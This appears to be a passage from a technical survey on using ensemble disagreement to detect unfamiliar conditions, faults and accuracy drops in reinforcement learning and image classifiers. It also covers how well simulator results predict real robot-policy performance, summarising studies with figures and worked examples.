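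The first experiments used small gridworlds of five by five cells, each with one goal and one lava cell. Stepping onto the lava counted as a catastrophe, while running out of time was an acceptable failure. A single network trained on 1,000 layouts still stepped onto lava in unfamiliar ones. Averaging the value estimates of nine separately trained networks reduced these catastrophes considerably. In one layout, one of the nine networks gave the move onto the lava the highest value, but the average of all nine favored a different move.

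A separate network that blocked moves it classified as dangerous also reduced catastrophes. However, with more than 100 training layouts, an agent with this blocker reached the goal less often than one without it. Kenton and colleagues suspect the blocker was too cautious.

The benefit of averaging largely disappeared in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps over lava to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents and combined them by majority vote or by averaging their action preferences. Neither method clearly reduced falls into lava, although there was a slight improvement after training on only 10 levels. They suggest this is because the dangerous action comes longer before the fall in CoinRun. In a gridworld, the dangerous move comes one step before the lava, whereas a CoinRun agent cannot correct its course once it has jumped. This explanation is plausible,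 but the two experiments also differed in the training algorithm and the number of ensemble members.

Disagreement was more useful as an alarm. Each agent in CoinRun has a value function, a network output that estimates the total reward still to come. Kenton and colleagues combined the five estimates into a score,

$$U=\alpha\mu+\beta\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ is their mean, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are chosen weights. The agent asks a human for help when $U$ exceeds a threshold.

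With $\alpha=-1$ and $\beta=1$, low expected reward and high disagreement both raise the alarm score. If all five agents estimate 3, then $U=-3$. If they estimate 5, 5, 5, 1 and −1, the mean is still 3, so an alarm based on the mean alone would give the same score. But the standard deviation is now 2.5, which raises $U$ to about −0.5.

Kenton and colleagues tested such alarms on 1,000 unfamiliar levels. When the agents had trained on 10 levels, including the ensemble's spread made it easier to predict whether an agent would fall into lava on the next step. It helped less when the alarm had to give ten steps' warning or when the agents had trained on more levels. The smaller benefit at ten steps limits the spread's practical value, because one step before a fall the agent may already be in the air, when it is too late to intervene.

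### Using disagreement to check the range

Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, use disagreement to decide whether a range of simulated conditions is wide enough. Their method, UARL, trains several critics, which are networks that estimate the future reward of taking an action in a given state. It works as follows:

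1. Collect recordings from the intended setting, for example by running an existing safe policy there.
2. Choose a range of simulated conditions, and a wider one that extends beyond it.
3. Train the policy and its critics to perform well in the chosen range. Also push the critics away from their usual training targets on data from the wider one.
4. Run the critics on the recordings and measure their disagreement.
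5. If it exceeds a threshold set from familiar simulated runs, add the wider range to the training conditions, choose a new range beyond it and repeat. Otherwise, release the policy.

Ordinary ensembles disagree outside the training data only if their random differences happen to have an effect there. UARL adds a penalty in step 3 to encourage disagreement. If $e$ is the gap between a critic's estimate and its training target, the penalty is proportional to $\exp(-e^2/2\delta^2)$. It is largest when the gap is zero and falls to almost zero once the gap is a few times $\delta$. The penalty therefore pushes each critic away from its own target, but it doesn't require the critics to move in different directions. If they all moved up by the same amount, they would reduce the penalty and still agree. Variety in direction has to come from the random starting weights.

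Danesh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged walker whose body mass they increased to five and then ten times its normal value. At each stage, disagreement consistently separated masses inside the current range from masses outside it. Four other ensemble methods did not separate them consistently. When the researchers ran the policies in the target conditions without the safety check, those with higher critic disagreement earned less reward. But they compared policies from successive stages of training, and the policy improved as the range widened, so the result does not show that disagreement could identify the worse of two policies from the same stage.

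They then applied UARL to ANYmal-D, a real four-legged robot, using ten recorded runs of a safe default policy. Training had varied the robot's body mass by up to 1 kg in either direction. The critics' disagreement on the recordings was above the threshold, so the method blocked the new policy even though it walked stably in simulation. After the researchers widened the range to 3 kg and trained further, the disagreement fell below the threshold. The robot then completed 60-second trials on concrete, carpet and terrazzo, and carried a 3 kg load without failing.

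These trials support the decision to release the second policy, but they cannot show that blocking the first was necessary, because the blocked policy never ran on the hardware. The 3 kg load was also at the edge of the new range, not beyond it.

UARL still requires someone to choose which conditions to vary. It widens one parameter at a time, over values the researchers set by hand, and its decision depends on recordings that represent the intended setting. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge these limits and note that part of their mathematical analysis can fail if all the critics converge to the same biased estimate.

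An experiment in *BCPPO* (2026) tests what disagreement between critics measures by deleting training examples with unusually large sensor readings. The control was a training set of the same size that kept some of them. Without those examples, the critics disagreed more on an input of the missing kind than on a familiar one 75.3% of the time, compared with 58.5% in the control. When the deleted examples were chosen by a random combination of readings instead, the figure rose from 57.1% in the control to 67.0%. Since the amount of data was the same, the absence of the deleted kind of example must have caused the increase.

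After the same deletions, disagreement ranked inputs by the critics' errors no better than before for large sensor readings, and only slightly better for the random combination. Critics usually learn partly from existing estimates of future reward, which can give them all the same bias. Training them directly on the rewards that followed improved the ranking for large sensor readings. *BCPPO* therefore treats disagreement as a sign of missing coverage, not as the probability of a rare failure or a guarantee of safety.

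### Detecting faults during a run

A robot's conditions can also change during a task, for example when a sensor fails or a motor wears out. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of fault, ranging from noisy sensors to a stuck engine. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs, then tested each fault in 20 runs of up to 500 steps, with the fault beginning a third of the way through.

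Many detectors' scores rise as a landing proceeds, so comparing the steps after a fault with those before it can make a detector look better than it is. Even on normal runs, ensemble disagreement was higher at a late step than at an early one about 67% of the time. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each step after a fault with the same step of a normal run that had the same random seed. Under this comparison, one detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, dropped from 90.1% to 53.9%, little better than chance.

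Averaged over the nine faults, disagreement ranked the faulty step higher 72.0% of the time, fourth among the eight detectors. The best detector, PEDM, scored 87.4% and is also an ensemble. Its members predict the lander's next state from its current state and the chosen action, and PEDM measures how far the closest of their sampled predictions is from the actual next state.

The disagreement detector also predicts the next state but never compares the prediction with the outcome. Suppose a fault doubles the size of each of the lander's movements. While the lander's states and actions are still familiar, the ensemble members can all make the same wrong prediction. PEDM can detect this error immediately, but disagreement rises only after the fault has carried the lander into unfamiliar states. Disagreement can still give a warning before an action, when there is no outcome to compare with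 the prediction.

A good ranking did not guarantee an early alarm. Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's alarm threshold at its highest score on a separate set of normal steps. PEDM then took an average of 272 steps to respond, out of a possible 334, while the disagreement detector took 132. A lower threshold would make PEDM faster but would also cause more false alarms. With thresholds low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps, PEDM would flag 38% of normal steps and the disagreement detector would flag 64%.

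These results come from one lander and one trained policy. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) extended the comparison to six environments, fifteen detectors and ten policies per environment. Its new detector, ACTI, uses one network to predict the next state and another to predict the previous state from the next. ACTI ranked the faulty step higher 95.8% of the time and outperformed PEDM. But a version without the backward network was not significantly worse at this ranking and raised alarms sooner, so the researchers recommend the simpler version.

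The larger study also shows that results from a single policy can be misleading. In a pilot with one policy and no matching of time steps, giving the detector the agent's chosen action seemed to improve its ranking by 9 percentage points, but with ten policies per environment and matched time steps, the improvement was 1 point.

How well a detector works depends heavily on the size of the fault. In the lunar lander, Mittag and colleagues varied a fault that enlarges every movement. PEDM ranked the faulty step higher 92.7% of the time when the fault multiplied movements by 2.2, and 60.8% of the time when it multiplied them by 1.15. For the larger study, they fixed the fault sizes before looking at any detector's results, which makes the comparison fairer because they could not choose sizes that favoured their own method. A developer would still need records from machines in use to know whether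 a typical fault enlarges movements by closer to 15% or 120%.

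## Benchmarks of disagreement on shifted data

A hospital that buys a new scanner soon has thousands of images from it, but no diagnoses to check a model's answers against. It can still run several networks on those images and count how often they disagree. Benchmarks can test whether this count predicts the error rate. Each benchmark pairs a training set with labelled data from another source, and researchers use the labels from that second source only to score the estimated error rate.

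### Confidence on corrupted images

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large comparison of uncertainty estimates on shifted data. It tested a single network's own probabilities, temperature scaling (which rescales those probabilities using held-out data), and ensembles of ten networks. It also tested dropout (repeated predictions with random units switched off), stochastic variational inference (which learns a distribution for every weight), and versions of both applied only to the last layer. The image tests used photographs distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each.

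Calibration is the match between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. When a calibrated classifier is 80% confident, it is right 80% of the time. If a classifier is right only 70% of the time at that confidence, the gap is 10 percentage points. The expected calibration error averages these gaps over all confidence levels, weighted by the number of predictions at each. The table gives this error in percentage points across the corrupted versions of two image collections. A quarter of the versions had an error above the upper quartile.

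| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Ensembles did best on most measures, and their advantage was largest under strong corruption. Networks with twice as many filters did not match them, so the gain did not come from size alone. Five members were enough for most of the gain. On handwritten digits, however, variational inference performed best under large shifts, and on advertising data the ensembles' calibration error was only average. Calibration got worse for every method as the shift grew.

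A classifier's average confidence estimates its accuracy with an error no larger than the calibration error. For a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, the calibration error was 11 points or more, even with an ensemble. Good calibration on ordinary test data did not prevent large calibration errors on corrupted data. Temperature scaling, which is tuned on ordinary data, gave good calibration under mild corruption but much worse calibration under strong corruption.

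### When disagreement equals error

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, used the disagreement rate itself as the estimate. They trained two networks of the same design on the same data with different random seeds, then counted how often the two chose different labels for unlabelled test images. This share was close to each network's error rate. On CIFAR-10, networks that differed only in their starting weights were wrong on 33.7% of images on average and disagreed on 30.7%. (Nakkiran and Bansal had reported a similar match in 2020 for networks trained on separate datasets.)

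The rate at which two networks disagree can differ from their error rate. If each network is wrong on a third of the images, they could make identical mistakes and never disagree, or make mistakes on entirely different images and disagree on two-thirds of them.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the rates match on average if the ensemble is calibrated in a particular sense. Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs, and consider all the photographs that 80% of the trained networks label as cats.

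1. Two networks chosen at random disagree on such a photograph with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%.
2. Calibration means that 80% of these photographs really show cats.
3. A random network mislabels 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs, so its error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

The same argument works for any other share of networks, so it covers the whole dataset. If only half of these photographs show cats, the error rate rises to 50% but disagreement stays at 32%. The calibration condition therefore rules out by assumption the shared errors that make disagreement unreliable.

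When calibration is imperfect, average disagreement and average error differ by at most a version of the calibration error that adds up the gaps for all classes. For the CIFAR-10 networks above, this limit was 9.8 points and the actual difference was 3.0 points.

Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four styles of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. For pretrained networks, disagreement on the new style was roughly equal to error, except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

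Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires labels that would give the error rate directly. Assuming instead that calibration carries over from the old data is risky, because Kirsch and Gal found that ensembles are less calibrated where their members disagree more, even on ordinary test data. The estimate is therefore least reliable when disagreement is high, which is when a developer most needs it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not establish when to expect good calibration.

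### Agreement-on-the-line

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) improves the estimate by using labelled data from the original source, which developers usually have. Miller and colleagues had already found that, across many models, accuracy on new data often follows a straight line when plotted against accuracy on the original data, but fitting that line requires labels from the new source. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of networks often follows almost the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels.

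The method uses the inverse normal function $\Phi^{-1}$, which turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 90% becomes 1.28. The points lie closer to a straight line once transformed.

1. Run several networks on data from both sources. For each pair, record the share of inputs on which they agree, once for the original data and once for the new data.
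2. Apply $\Phi^{-1}$ to all these shares.
3. Fit a line to the pairs, with slope $a$ and intercept $b$, that predicts agreement on the new data from agreement on the original data.
4. Apply the same line to each network's accuracy:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{original accuracy})+b .$$

Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 80% of the original inputs and 60% of the new ones, while another agrees on 92% and 78%. After these shares are converted to normal quantiles, the line through the two points has a slope of about 0.9 and an intercept of about −0.5. A network with 90% accuracy on the original data has a quantile of 1.28, so the formula gives 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.65. This corresponds to a predicted accuracy of about 74% on the new data.

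If this network belongs to the pair that agrees on 78% of the new inputs, using agreement as the estimate of accuracy would give 78%, which is 4 points higher than the estimate from the line. The line corrects for the fact that the pair agreed more often than its members were right on the original data (92% against 90%).

A second version of the method also uses each network's own agreement with the others on the new data. For networks $i$ and $j$, write $A$ for accuracy and $G$ for agreement after the transformation, with a prime for the new data. Then

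$$\frac{A'_i+A'_j}{2}=G'_{ij}+a\left(\frac{A_i+A_j}{2}-G_{ij}\right).$$

Each pair of networks gives one such equation, so three networks are enough to solve for all three unknown accuracies. If two networks are each 90% accurate on the original inputs and agree on 92% of them, but agree on only 70% of the new inputs, the equation gives an average accuracy of 66% on the new inputs.

Baek and colleagues tested the second version on eight datasets where the points lay close to a line. Its average error ranged from 0.3 points on microscope images of cells to 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected version of CIFAR-10. On satellite images from later years and other regions, its average error was 1.3 points, compared with 9.0 for plain agreement. A developer would have to label roughly 700 images to match that 1.3-point error for a classifier with about 75% accuracy. The method doesn't need a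 large collection of networks, since with snapshots from a single training run its average error was 2.2 points on one dataset and 3.6 on another.

### When the line fails

A developer can check the method without labels by seeing whether the agreement points lie on a line. Baek and colleagues measure this with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect line. On six of their eight main datasets, $R^2$ was at least 0.97 for both accuracy and agreement. On Camelyon17, where networks look for cancer in tissue images from a new hospital, it was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement. On iWildCam, which uses photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, it was 0.74 for accuracy and 0.42 for agreement. From the low agreement values, a developer would have known not to trust the estimates for these two datasets, which were wrong by about 5 points on average. Labelling around 40 or 50 images would have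 given equally accurate estimates.

Agreement between networks can fit a line closely and still give a poor estimate of accuracy, because accuracy can follow a different line. On CIFAR-10.2, $R^2$ for agreement was 0.996, but the slope was 0.84 for agreement and 0.77 for accuracy. For a network with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the agreement line gives a predicted accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10.2, while the accuracy line gives 76%. Detecting this kind of failure requires labels from the new source.

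It is unclear why the two lines match. Baek and colleagues also tried random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other kinds of model, but the lines matched only for neural networks. They present the match as an observation and do not claim it is universal.

### Fine-tuned foundation models

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to a task, often by fine-tuning it briefly on task data. Copies fine-tuned from the same model can be too alike for their agreement to be useful. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways to make the copies differ: giving the last layer random starting weights, shuffling the order of the training data, and training each copy on a random part of the data.

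Only random starting weights reliably made the two lines match. With the other methods, the copies agreed almost as often on new data as on the original data, so the estimated accuracy was too high. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average error was 14.6% of the true accuracy with random starting weights and 37.0% with shuffled data. For language models answering questions about Reddit posts, the average errors were 3.5% and 9.6% of the true score, respectively.

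The toy model of the robot's stopping distance may explain this. Its members disagreed about wet floors only because of their starting weights, and shuffling the dry walks would have made no difference.

Even the better figure for corrupted images, an error of 14.6%, is fairly poor, since it amounts to about 9 percentage points if the true accuracy is 60%. The language models in these comparisons, GPT-2 Medium and OPT-125M, are tiny by current standards. Developers can also build an ensemble by fine-tuning several different foundation models for the same task. The lines for accuracy and agreement also matched in these mixed ensembles on language tasks, which is convenient for developers who can download models that others have already fine-tuned.

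### A wider comparison

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of predicting accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. The datasets include corrupted photographs, drawings, satellite images, medical scans and two collections of text. Each method's score is the rank correlation between its predictions and the models' true accuracies on the new data. The score is 1 if the method ranks the models perfectly, 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the true one, and −1 if it ranks them in exactly the reverse order.

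Yu and colleagues consider a method effective on a dataset if its score is above 0.7. These four methods had the highest average scores:

| Method | What it measures | Average score | Effective on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average thresholded confidence | Share of inputs on which one network's confidence exceeds a threshold | 0.68 | 19 of 29 datasets |
| Agreement-on-the-line | Agreement between pairs of networks | 0.67 | 20 of 29 |
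| Thresholded optimal transport | Distance between predicted labels on new data and true labels on original data | 0.59 | 18 of 29 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | Whether a predicted label stays the same when the input changes slightly | 0.51 | 15 of 27 |

Agreement was no better overall than the confidence of a single network, at least for ranking models. It did very well on most corrupted images, but it scored −0.64 on Camelyon17 and −0.53 on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, so using it to choose between models on those two datasets would tend to select the worse ones.

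Agreement scored 0.979 on RxRx1, the microscope images of cells from new laboratory batches, even though the networks were poorly calibrated there. It scored 0.926 on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic images, where calibration was much better. Yu and colleagues conclude that agreement can predict performance without calibration. This is consistent with the theorem of Jiang and colleagues, in which calibration is sufficient but not necessary.

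Ranking models is also easier than estimating their error rates. The simple version of agreement-on-the-line predicts every network's accuracy from the same rising line, so the predicted ranking is the same as the ranking by accuracy on the original data. A high ranking score may then mean only that models that did well on the original data also do well on the new data. The evidence on RxRx1 is better because Baek and colleagues' accuracy estimates were within 0.3 points of the actual accuracy on average.

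The worst results came from three datasets that test a group for which a pattern in the training data is misleading. In CelebA, networks learn to recognise blond hair from photographs in which most blond people are women, and the test set contains 180 photographs of blond men. The networks tend to confidently label these men as not blond, and agreement scored 0.16. For comparison, Yu and colleagues split the four-style picture collection by category, which creates groups without a misleading pattern. Agreement scored between 0.68 and 0.92 on these groups, so the misleading pattern rather than the grouping probably caused the failures.

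### Same test score, different behaviour

How much networks agree on shifted data depends on whether the training data leave their behaviour there undetermined or lead them all to the same mistake. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied the first case in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data but may behave differently elsewhere.

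In one example, D'Amour and colleagues used a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned it ten times, changing only the random seed, and tested the resulting models on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The models' scores varied more on these images than on the standard test set. Some extra variation is normal in a smaller sample, and the new camera had only 287 images compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test that allowed for this still found a difference (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

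A clinic that trained only one of these models could not have told from the standard test whether it would work well with the new camera. The clinic could have discovered the problem without any new diagnoses by training several models and comparing their predictions, because models that behave this differently also disagree. D'Amour and colleagues measured disagreement on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects taken from unusual angles. Pairs of ImageNet networks disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs from the same categories and on 50.9% of the ObjectNet photographs. For a larger pretrained design, the figures were 9.4% and 25.3%.

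They contrast this with failures in which the training data favour the wrong pattern. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they thought were cancerous, and a network learned to rely on the marks. Training on those photographs encourages every network to do the same, whatever its seed, so all of them could agree on a wrong answer for a lesion without ink. The blond men in CelebA are a similar case.

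*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) addresses the possibility that different random seeds do not make networks different enough. The method adds one training penalty that pushes the networks to respond to different features of the input and another that keeps those features realistic. In one test, three networks gave the same answers to most questions about images while relying on different parts of the image. Such networks could reveal an alternative to a shared shortcut, but only if the training data contain another feature that also predicts the label. Even then, someone has to decide which feature is the right one.

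Teney and colleagues also argue that accuracy on the original data cannot identify the best model for new data without further assumptions. Baek and colleagues recommend choosing a model by that accuracy when the agreement points lie on a line. The two positions are compatible because Baek and colleagues also use unlabelled data from the new source, which provide evidence that the original data lack, and assume that accuracy follows a line whenever agreement does.

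### Who chose the shifts

Researchers chose all of these shifts. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers build image benchmarks by changing the style, background or camera location, adding artificial corruption, or varying the mix of people in the pictures. Most datasets contain only one kind of change, but a hospital may get a new scanner, new staff and a different mix of patients in the same year.

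Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets in ODP-Bench. This 69% share can't be read as the chance that agreement will work for the next hospital, because the datasets are not a random sample of deployments. The share depends heavily on which datasets the researchers included. Agreement was effective on 12 of the 14 datasets that are variations on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, and on 8 of the other 15. Using the share to predict success in a new deployment would apply the coverage assumption to whole datasets instead of single test conditions.

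ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a leading model of the time had misclassified. Agreement scored 0.20 on this dataset, which shows that the method can fail on images chosen for being difficult. The low score is weak evidence about ordinary use, where images aren't selected this way.

Nearly all of these benchmarks also score separate predictions on fixed inputs, but a robot's mistake changes its next input, so a small error can grow until the robot falls.

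## Paired trials of robot policies in simulation and reality

Researchers who run the same policy in a simulator and on a real robot usually don't know the real friction, motor delays or lighting, so they cannot tell how far the real conditions are from the sampled range. But they can measure how much the policy's performance in the simulator differed from its performance on the robot in their laboratory.

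### OpenAI's robot hand

A well-known early case is a human-shaped robot hand that OpenAI trained entirely in simulation to turn a block to requested orientations. The score was the number of rotations the hand completed in a row, up to 50, before it dropped the block or took too long. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI describes drawing new physical properties for each training episode:

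| Parameter | Range, relative to the default |
|---|---|
| Size of the block | 95% to 105% |
| Masses of the block and the parts of the hand | 50% to 150% |
| Friction | 70% to 130% |
| Damping in the joints | 30% to 300% |
| Strength of the motors' response | 75% to 150% |

The simulator also varied gravity and the joint limits slightly, and added sensor noise, delays, slack in the motors and random pushes on the block. The policy trained with all of these randomisations averaged 18.8 rotations over ten trials on the real hand, with results ranging from 1 to 50. A policy trained without any randomisation averaged 1.1 and completed no rotations in six of its ten trials. Leaving out only the variation in physical properties reduced the average to 3.5, while leaving out only the sensor noise reduced it to 15.1.

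Randomisation helped a great deal, but the fully randomised policy still averaged 43.4 rotations in simulation, more than twice its result on the real hand.

OpenAI had chosen these ranges by hand. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), it introduced automatic domain randomisation, which widens each range as the policy improves:

1. Start with ranges that contain only the default value of each parameter.
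2. Train the policy on conditions drawn from the current ranges. In some runs, set one parameter exactly to the lower or upper edge of its range and draw the others as usual.
3. Store the scores for each edge separately, and average them once there are enough.
4. If the average is above a high threshold, move that edge outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move the edge inwards. Then clear the stored scores and continue.

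For example, if friction currently varies between 90% and 110% of the default and the policy does well at 110%, the upper edge might move to 112%. The final range, like the one Mozifian and colleagues' search finds, depends on what the policy can handle in the simulator and contains no information about the real hand.

OpenAI compared six policies on the block task, running 500 simulated trials and ten real ones for each. The width in this table is the average logarithm of the ranges' widths. For the policy with hand-chosen ranges, OpenAI kept the policy fixed and used the automatic method to find the widest ranges the policy could handle.

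| Training ranges | Width | Rotations in simulation | Rotations on the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, stopped very early | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Chosen by hand | −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, very large | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, largest | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Simulated scores predicted real ones poorly. The policy with hand-chosen ranges did slightly better in simulation than the one with large automatic ranges, but achieved only a fifth as many rotations on the real hand. Both had trained for about 14 days, so training time doesn't explain the difference. Sorting the policies by width puts them in the same order as their real scores, which suggests that a policy's tolerance of varied conditions predicted real performance better than its average simulated score did. However, six policies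 with ten real trials each are not much evidence for a general rule.

Results on the real hand also changed between tests. When OpenAI reran the 2018 policy for this comparison, it averaged 4.0 rotations, down from 18.8.

### Choosing among 60 grasping policies

A developer who tries many randomisation settings may not have enough robot time to test all the resulting policies. In *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021) asked whether simulation and a few real photographs could rank the policies without testing each one on the robot. They trained 60 policies to pick up a small cube with a robot arm, using 20 randomisation settings with three random seeds each. The settings varied what the camera saw, such as textures and lighting, but not the physics.

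Two rounds of real trials were used to find the true ranking. Each policy made 49 grasping attempts per round, and the trials took about 130 robot hours in total. Success rates averaged about 30% and ranged from 0% to 92% across policies. The rankings from the two rounds had a correlation of 0.97, so chance in the real trials had little effect on the order.

Their score for a policy combines two tests:

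1. Run the policy in 2,000 simulated episodes with textures and lighting held out from training, and record how well it does.
2. Run it in its own training conditions and record the activity in one layer of its network. Fit a statistical model to this activity.
3. Feed real images through the network and compute how probable the resulting activity is under that model. A low probability means that reality looks out-of-distribution to this policy.
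4. Rescale each of the two results so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1, then multiply them.

The second test needs only one network per policy, so it does not use disagreement between models. It also needs little real data. The main results used 100 images from a scripted demonstration, and 64 images of starting positions worked about as well.

Leibovich and colleagues tried 225 combinations of network layer, statistical model, simulated test and measure of success. The combined score ranked the policies better than simulation alone in 87% of the combinations, and better than the real images alone in 86%. All the combinations use the same 60 policies and real trials, so 87% isn't the chance that the method would help with another robot.

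Adding the real images improved the rank correlation by 53% on average when the simulated test had no randomisation, but by only 5% when it had heavy randomisation. A developer with a varied simulated test would therefore gain little from the images on a task like this one.

The combined score also depends on which policies are in the set. Because of the rescaling, adding one terrible policy can change the scores of all the others, so a score of 0.8 can't be used on its own to estimate how often the arm will drop the cube.

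### Correlation and rank violation

Two measures are now common in paired trials. Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$ and $S_i$ its simulated success rate, for $N$ policies with averages $\bar R$ and $\bar S$. The Pearson correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}} .$$

It is 1 if the points $(R_i,S_i)$ lie on any rising straight line. The mean maximum rank violation is

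$$\mathrm{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_i \max_j\,|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf 1\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big].$$

For each policy, this metric looks at the other policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest difference in real performance. It then averages these differences over all policies. The result is 0 if the simulator orders every pair correctly.

Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 70% and 60% of real runs, and in 98%, 96% and 94% of simulated ones. Then $r=1$ and the rank violation is 0, so the simulator scores perfectly on both measures. But the best policy fails in 20% of real runs and only 2% of simulated ones, so a buyer who relied on the simulated figure would expect a tenth of the actual number of failures.

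If the simulator swapped the order of the first two policies, giving them 96% and 98%, $r$ would fall to 0.5. The first two policies would each have a violation of 10 points and the third would have none, so the average would be 6.7 points. For the six OpenAI policies in the table above, $r$ is about 0.67 and the rank violation is 3.6 rotations.

### Scanned scenes

Recent paired studies mostly test policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Developers train these policies on recordings of real robots, so an artificial-looking simulator can make a good policy fail.

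*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds the simulator from the real scene. A person films the scene for a few minutes, and software turns the video into a realistic three-dimensional copy. A separate model generates the loose objects from photographs, and a physics engine computes how everything moves. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work. Unlike DROPO, *PolaRiS* does not fit the physics settings to recordings and mostly uses the defaults.

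Jain and colleagues set up six scenes in two laboratories and scanned each one to make a simulated copy. The tasks included stacking blocks, moving a cup and putting tape into a container. They ran each policy 20 times in each real scene and 50 times in its simulated copy. The correlation between real and simulated results averaged 0.9, and the lowest in any scene was 0.81.

Jain and colleagues reached these figures only after briefly fine-tuning the policies on about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes. Without this step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies. To find out why, they combined images from one setting with arm motion from the other. A policy that saw real images did no worse when the simulator determined the arm's motion, but its performance dropped by about 25% when it saw simulated images while the real arm moved. The remaining problem was therefore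 mainly in the images. The drawback of fine-tuning is that a developer who deploys the original policy has tested a slightly different one.

Jain and colleagues also tested their policies on LIBERO, the benchmark on which Kim's fine-tuned model did well before it failed in ROBOGATE. Nearly all the policies succeeded in 90% to 95% of LIBERO runs, although some performed well on the real arm and others poorly.

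*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators, using five policies and nine tabletop tasks. It also changes the appearance of the scene, the layout, the wording of the instruction and the object to be handled. Each combination of policy, task and change had 20 simulated runs and 5 real ones.

The best simulator, REALM, had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the real results. Another, VLA-Arena, averaged 0.58. Its ranking of the policies matched the real one perfectly when the wording changed but had zero correlation with it when the appearance changed, so a simulator that works for one kind of change may be useless for another.

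The simulators also differed in which changes reduced the policies' performance most. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects reduced it most, followed by new layouts. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena new layouts had by far the largest effect. A developer relying on VLA-Arena might therefore have focused on the less serious problem.

Fine-tuning the policies on ten demonstrations per task in REALM raised the average rank correlation to 0.875. With 20 demonstrations, the simulator was worse than before at showing which changes hurt performance most, probably because the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks. Jain and colleagues also found that too much fine-tuning lowered the correlation.

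### Generated video as a simulator

A video model can replace the physics engine. It receives the current image and the robot's next action, generates the next image and passes it back to the policy. Nobody has to specify friction or mass, but the model can only produce effects it learned from video.

Jain and colleagues (2025) found one such model unreliable. Objects often changed shape or vanished when the arm touched them, and the rank violation was 0.22. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) got much better results with a model trained partly on its own imperfect predictions, so that small errors were less likely to grow. They started with the first images of real episodes from RoboArena, a large evaluation with real robot arms, and ran eight policies from there in generated video. An AI model then scored the 4,186 runs from 0 to 5. The correlation with the RoboArena results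 was 0.989.

A run can get 3 or 4 points on this score if the generated video breaks down after the robot has reached the object, because the breakdown is not the policy's fault. This rule is sensible for comparing policies, but it means the score does not measure the probability of success. When Jeon and colleagues used plain success rates instead, the correlation fell to 0.901.

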